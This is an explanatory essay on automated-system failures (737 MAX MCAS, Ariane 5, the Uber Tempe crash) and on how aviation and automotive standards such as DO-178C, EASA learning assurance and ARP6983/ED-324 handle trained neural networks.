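On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

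On both flights, MCAS acted much as Boeing had designed it, but its rule, like the Airbus's at Warsaw, depended on a misleading measurement. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. But the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Anyone can see which part of the accident each change addresses. Even so, American regulators did not let the aircraft fly passengers again until November 2020.

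### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine aligned the navigation unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This was useful on Ariane 4 when a countdown stopped and restarted, but Ariane 5 did not need it.

The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted. The failure then spread in three steps:

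1. The backup navigation unit shut down. A fraction of a second later the main unit did the same, because it was running the same program.
2. The main unit sent out an error report, which the flight computer read as flight data.
3. The flight computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that didn't exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The programmers had known that such conversions could fail. They protected four of the seven at risk and left the other three unprotected to save computing time, expecting those values to stay small. The values did stay small on Ariane 4, but the official inquiry found that the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

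Distribution shift can therefore affect a hand-written program as much as a trained one. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the program would work, but only on similar flights. A development in B would have produced a proof obligation that the number always fits into 16 bits. To prove it, the engineers would have had to write down a limit on horizontal speed, which somebody could later have compared with Ariane 5's speed.

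### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car combined learned perception with hand-written rules, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Software |
|---|---|
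| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to "other" |
| 4.2 | Changes it back to vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Changes to bicycle, recognises that a collision is likely and starts a one-second delay |
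| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alarm and begins to slow down |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and past positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's developers had programmed the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay was supposed to give the software time to recheck the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator was watching a video on a phone. The investigators gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

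A rough calculation separates the effect of the unstable classification from that of the delay. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, or 19.2 m/s. If it could brake at 7 m/s², it needed 26 metres to stop, which it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, slightly too late to stop. Braking fully at that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 miles per hour, but with the delay the car hit Herzberg at 39. The unstable classification therefore made the collision unavoidable for the software, and the hand-written delay made it much more severe.

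Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it. Both changes were to written rules, and they made the car less dependent on correct classification without improving the classification.

### Comparing the causes

Most of these failures had several causes:

| Failure | Wrong specification | Wrong assumption | Wrong perception | Unfamiliar situation |
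|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Act repeatedly on one sensor | Pilots will react within seconds | Sensor gives a false angle | – |
| Ariane 5 | New trajectory missing | The number fits into 16 bits | – | Faster horizontal flight |
| Uber | Wait one second before braking | The operator is watching | Object's type keeps changing | Pedestrian away from a crosswalk |
| Waymo, closed freeways | – | – | Construction zones not recognised | Temporary closures |

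The table omits the school bus cases because the public accounts don't establish a cause. The dashes for Waymo mean only that nobody has reported such a cause.

In the 737 MAX and Ariane 5 accidents, people had specified the wrong behavior for the software or made false assumptions about the world. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented these accidents. Checking the assumptions behind such a proof might have, since each was a short statement that an expert could have questioned.

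Such a statement is harder to find for a learned system. "Recognises construction zones", for example, has no exact definition, so after retraining the developers can only test more examples and wait for reports from the road. The Uber car shows that written rules around a network can still be worth examining, because they decide what happens when the network is unsure.

### What gets counted

Accidents like these show how systems fail but not how often. People investigate disasters thoroughly and rarely write about uneventful flights. Rule-based automation has also been in service for decades longer than learned driving, so it has had more time to produce famous failures.

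The crash statistics have the opposite bias, because companies choose whether to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. They found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but nobody outside the company knew how many miles those cars had driven. The companies also write the crash reports themselves. Cruise failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and later settled with NHTSA over it. Counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents that month.

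Recalls can make robotaxis look worse than human drivers. Thousands of cars run the same software, so one flaw leads to a recall of the whole fleet, whereas a person who illegally passes a school bus gets a ticket at most. But a single update can also correct every car at once if it works.

Only the operator and the toolmaker have reported the clean record of driverless trains, but even complete records would not show whether rule-based or learned systems are safer. A robotaxi has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and police officers, which a metro train does not, and this difference alone could explain a large gap in accident rates.

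## How regulators and standards weigh the evidence

In aviation, regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decide whether the evidence about a machine is good enough for a given use. Manufacturers consult technical standards to learn what evidence to provide.

### An assurance case for the bumper robot

An assurance case consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the bumper robot to a hospital. It claims that if the robot's bumper hits a patient's leg, the robot never pushes for more than a fifth of a second. The argument has three steps:

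| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor reads *contact* whenever the bumper touches a leg | 1,000 test presses without a miss |
| The controller commands "backward" within a tenth of a second | Proof from the four-row table, and a clock that gives ten readings a second |
| The motor reverses within another tenth of a second | Timings with a full battery and a nearly empty one |

The claim follows if all three steps are true. The first is the weakest, because by the 3/n rule, 1,000 presses without a miss show only that the sensor probably misses no more than three contacts in 1,000, not that it never misses one. A reviewer should also point out that the robot could be dangerous even if the claim is true, because it has no sensor at the back and may reverse away from one patient and into another.

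### What the older standards take for granted

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B, C and D (minor) to E (none). Engineers refine the aircraft requirements into software requirements, then refine those until a programmer can turn them into code. They link every requirement to the code that implements it and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

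At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. MCAS, the function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, originally pushed the nose down if three conditions held. Four tests are enough for such a rule:

| Angle reading high | Flaps up | Autopilot off | Push nose down |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
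| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |

Each of the last three rows differs from the first in one condition. Any program that follows the rule passes all four tests, even though the rule relied on a single sensor. Engineers have to find that kind of mistake in a separate safety assessment, which examines what happens to the aircraft when each part fails.

A supplement called DO-333 lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal proof. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true. Two tools in the 2025 neural network verification competition would not qualify, because they reported proofs of false claims. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary, because a proof is about a model of the system.

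The tools engineers use may need approval too. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a language model that writes proofs would not need approval, but the program that checks them would.

The rail standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, highly recommended formal methods for the two highest safety levels. Proof had already replaced unit tests on Line 14 of the Paris Métro. EN 50128 also advised against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety-related software. ISO 26262, the equivalent for cars, recommends formal verification at the upper two of its four levels. All these standards assume that people can describe what the software should do in enough detail for a programmer to write it.

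### Where a trained network breaks the chain

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer go through the steps that fail for a neural network. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would like to use such networks.

The three-weight bumper network shows the problem. The requirement "reverse on contact" does not correspond to any one of the weights −4.1, −3.7 and 1.9, because the network's output depends on all three together. An engineer can trace the ordinary code that does the arithmetic to the requirement "multiply each input by its weight and add the results", but a network that failed to reverse on contact could also meet that requirement.

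Code coverage fails for a similar reason. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A tester could reach that figure for the bumper network with one reading of *clear* and never find out what the robot does on contact.

Nobody wrote the detailed requirements that a neural network's weights are supposed to implement, so the chain from requirement to code is broken even when the network is fully deterministic. Some people in the field blame the difficulty on nondeterminism. The web page of EUROCAE's WG-114, a European standards committee, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is mostly wrong for a frozen network, whose outputs Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as neither random nor unpredictable.

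Much of the old process still works. Engineers can write requirements for the whole system, keep track of versions, and apply DO-178C to the ordinary software around the network. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft. The conversion may change the network's answers, so engineers now have to check for that too.

### Learning assurance, step by step

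EASA's replacement for the missing links is called learning assurance. It consists of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the way a network learned, so that people can be justifiably confident that it meets its requirements and copes with data it has not seen. The steps come from a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024, along with the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues:

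1. **Operating domain.** The developer lists the conditions in which the network will work, with a range for each. For a camera that looks at a runway, these might include the time of day, rain, the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and blur from vibration. The network's domain may be narrower than the aircraft's, for instance if the aircraft flies at night but the network works only by day.
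2. **Data requirements.** The developer states how accurate the data must be, where it came from, who labelled it and how, and how completely it covers the domain. There must be three separate sets. The developer trains the network on the first, uses the second to compare versions during development, and keeps the third for the final test.
3. **Training.** The developer documents every step from the raw data to the finished network, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how a particular version came about. Training takes place on the ground, and the weights then stay fixed.
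4. **Generalisation.** The developer has to show that the network will also perform well on new data from the same domain, and put a number on how much worse it could be. The developer also tests small disturbances and unusual conditions, then checks that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one that was trained.
5. **Monitoring.** In service, the system checks whether its inputs are still inside the domain and records data for safety reviews and accident investigators. If the world drifts away from the training data, the operator should find out.

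The first step partly serves as a specification. An engineer can require the network to work in rain and then check the data for images of rain. But a list of conditions cannot provide a rule for every image that meets them.

EASA cautions that current technology may not be good enough for some of the objectives. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports harsher criticism from other researchers, who accept the general process but say that developers can check some objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that regulators have not said which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives.

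For these reasons, the 2024 guidance keeps networks out of level A and B functions. Networks that learn from unlabelled data may be used only in level D functions. EASA intends to revisit these limits as people gain experience.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist or work alongside people, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The public could comment until March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA handles early applications case by case.

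EASA is updating its guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026, it released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, so a manufacturer does not have to prove the same software twice in different ways. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the first edition will cover only levels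 C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

The FAA has started with individual products instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps updating its weights in service. The first approvals will be for learned AI only. The roadmap also warns engineers not to personify AI, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it.

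One of the FAA's first cases was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing, so engineers can presumably work out the right answer for any input, but they have no such reference for a network that reads camera images.

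For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends the older car safety standards to AI and calls for an assurance argument that covers the data, the training and the monitoring of cars on the road. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 written mainly by Philip Koopman, calls for a complete assurance case from the developer of an autonomous product. It sets no required crash rate and prescribes no technology, so a reviewer has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

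In 2020 the United Nations adopted Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. It combines driving tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for a vote in June 2026, adds a full safety case and reports from cars in service.

### A runway system at level A

No regulator has a settled method for assessing a neural network whose failure could be catastrophic. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) developed a possible safety argument for one in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Most of them work for GE Aerospace, and their system is hypothetical. The FAA funded the study, but it is not FAA policy.

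The system keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and on each wing feed three separate units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unusual images and a network that estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. The flight management system compares the three estimates and steers through the autopilot.

For the network, Paul and colleagues used an existing model with four small layers, which takes an image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Its developers had trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator. The next table compares it with a version trained only on afternoon images. The figures are average squared errors, added up over the two outputs:

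| Test images | Trained on afternoon only | Trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Morning | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Overcast | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Night | 68.9 | 15.7 |

The first column shows why the operating domain has to be defined before the data are collected. A developer who forgot about night landings would see excellent results on afternoon images and have no warning that the system fails at night. Even with night images in the training data, the error at night is four to six times as large as in the other conditions. The error figures also combine distance and angle, so they do not show whether the aircraft would stay on the runway.

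The argument rests on three properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards for software such as neural networks:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements do not call for does no unacceptable harm.

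The unneeded routine that destroyed the first Ariane 5 is an example of missing innocuity. An engineer could have found that routine in the code and removed it, but nobody can reliably tell which requirement a given part of a neural network serves.

Paul and colleagues therefore assess innocuity by starting from possible accidents. Engineers list every way the network's behaviour could contribute to an accident and write a requirement to address each one, either for the network or for the equipment that uses its output. If the list is complete and every requirement is met, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, whatever that part does.

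For example, they require the training data to include all known variations that could affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks, so that the network can deal with small disturbances. A network cannot detect by itself that its estimate from an ordinary image is wrong, so they also require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

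The second requirement does not cover mistakes that all three networks share. If they learned from the same kind of images, they may all make the same mistake at night, and the system will announce nothing because their estimates agree. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about separately written programs. The announcement also achieves little in the version without a human supervisor, unless other equipment can take over the steering.

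Paul and colleagues acknowledge the larger problem that it is hard to prove a list of failures is complete. They also leave open how a filter should recognise an unusual image, how to measure whether a data set represents the real world, and how to give a network a probability of failure as engineers do for a sensor. They supply the structure of the argument and some example requirements, but each premise would still need evidence from a real product.

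By a rough calculation, the test evidence falls far short of the usual target for a catastrophic failure, which is less than one in a billion hours. If the network had given an acceptable answer on all 26,396 test images, the 3/n rule would limit its rate of bad answers to about one in 8,800, or one every two and a half hours at one image a second. One bad answer need not cause an accident, and three independent networks would do much better than one. But images taken a second apart on the same runway are far from independent, so the true limit is weaker than this calculation gives.

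### Should a learned system have to meet the old standard?

EASA's conference paper states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further by arguing that people must be able to examine how an AI system produces its outputs. The association therefore considers "black box" systems unsuitable, and it says that calling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. A large vision network would not meet the association's requirement for examinable outputs, no matter how well it performed.

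There is a good argument for this strictness. As Butler and Finelli argued, testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation requires. With written software, reviewers can at least trace each line to a requirement. If they can neither measure the failure rate nor read the program, they have little reason to trust the system with people's lives.

Critics of the old standard reply that it measures how carefully people worked, not how safe the product is. Complete links and tests for the original MCAS rule would still have left the single sensor in place. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a related complaint about the draft ARP6983/ED-324, which it thinks emphasizes the development process too much and the finished network too little. The FAA would prefer evidence about the network itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely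 the data covers the inputs it will receive.

The old standard can also bar a system that would save lives. EASA accepts that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. Paul and colleagues mention Helios Airways Flight 522, which lost cabin pressure in August 2005. The pilots fell unconscious, the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died. An automatic landing system that worked nine times out of ten would fall far short of level A, but it would have given those passengers a good chance of surviving.

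The difficulty is that such a system might also take over when the pilots are well. Let f be the share of flights on which the whole crew is incapacitated, and g the share on which the system takes over by mistake and the crew cannot stop it. If it lands safely 90% of the time, it saves 0.9f of all flights and loses 0.1g. It does more good than harm if

g < 9f.

If the crew is incapacitated on one flight in 50 million, the system may take over by mistake on no more than about one flight in 5.6 million. This strict limit applies to the trigger, not the network. The trigger could be a written rule, such as taking over when nobody in the cockpit has answered several alarms, and engineers could develop that rule to level A by the usual process.

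People who demand "the same standard" may mean the same level of safety or the same kind of evidence. Demanding the same kind of evidence makes little sense for a neural network, because full code coverage would be trivial to achieve and would show nothing. Demanding the same level of safety is reasonable, but how to meet that demand depends on the machine. Regulators can give real weight to robotaxi crash statistics, but catastrophic airliner failures are too rare for this approach, so regulators depend on proof and careful development.

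Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not currently let a network meet a lower standard just because it is part of a larger system, such as one where a proved runtime monitor protects an unproved network. That seems too strict where the monitor has its own sensors and a fallback that always works, since the safety proof then does not depend on the network. The rule is easier to defend for the runway system, which has no simple fallback at high speed and checks its three networks only by comparing them with each other.
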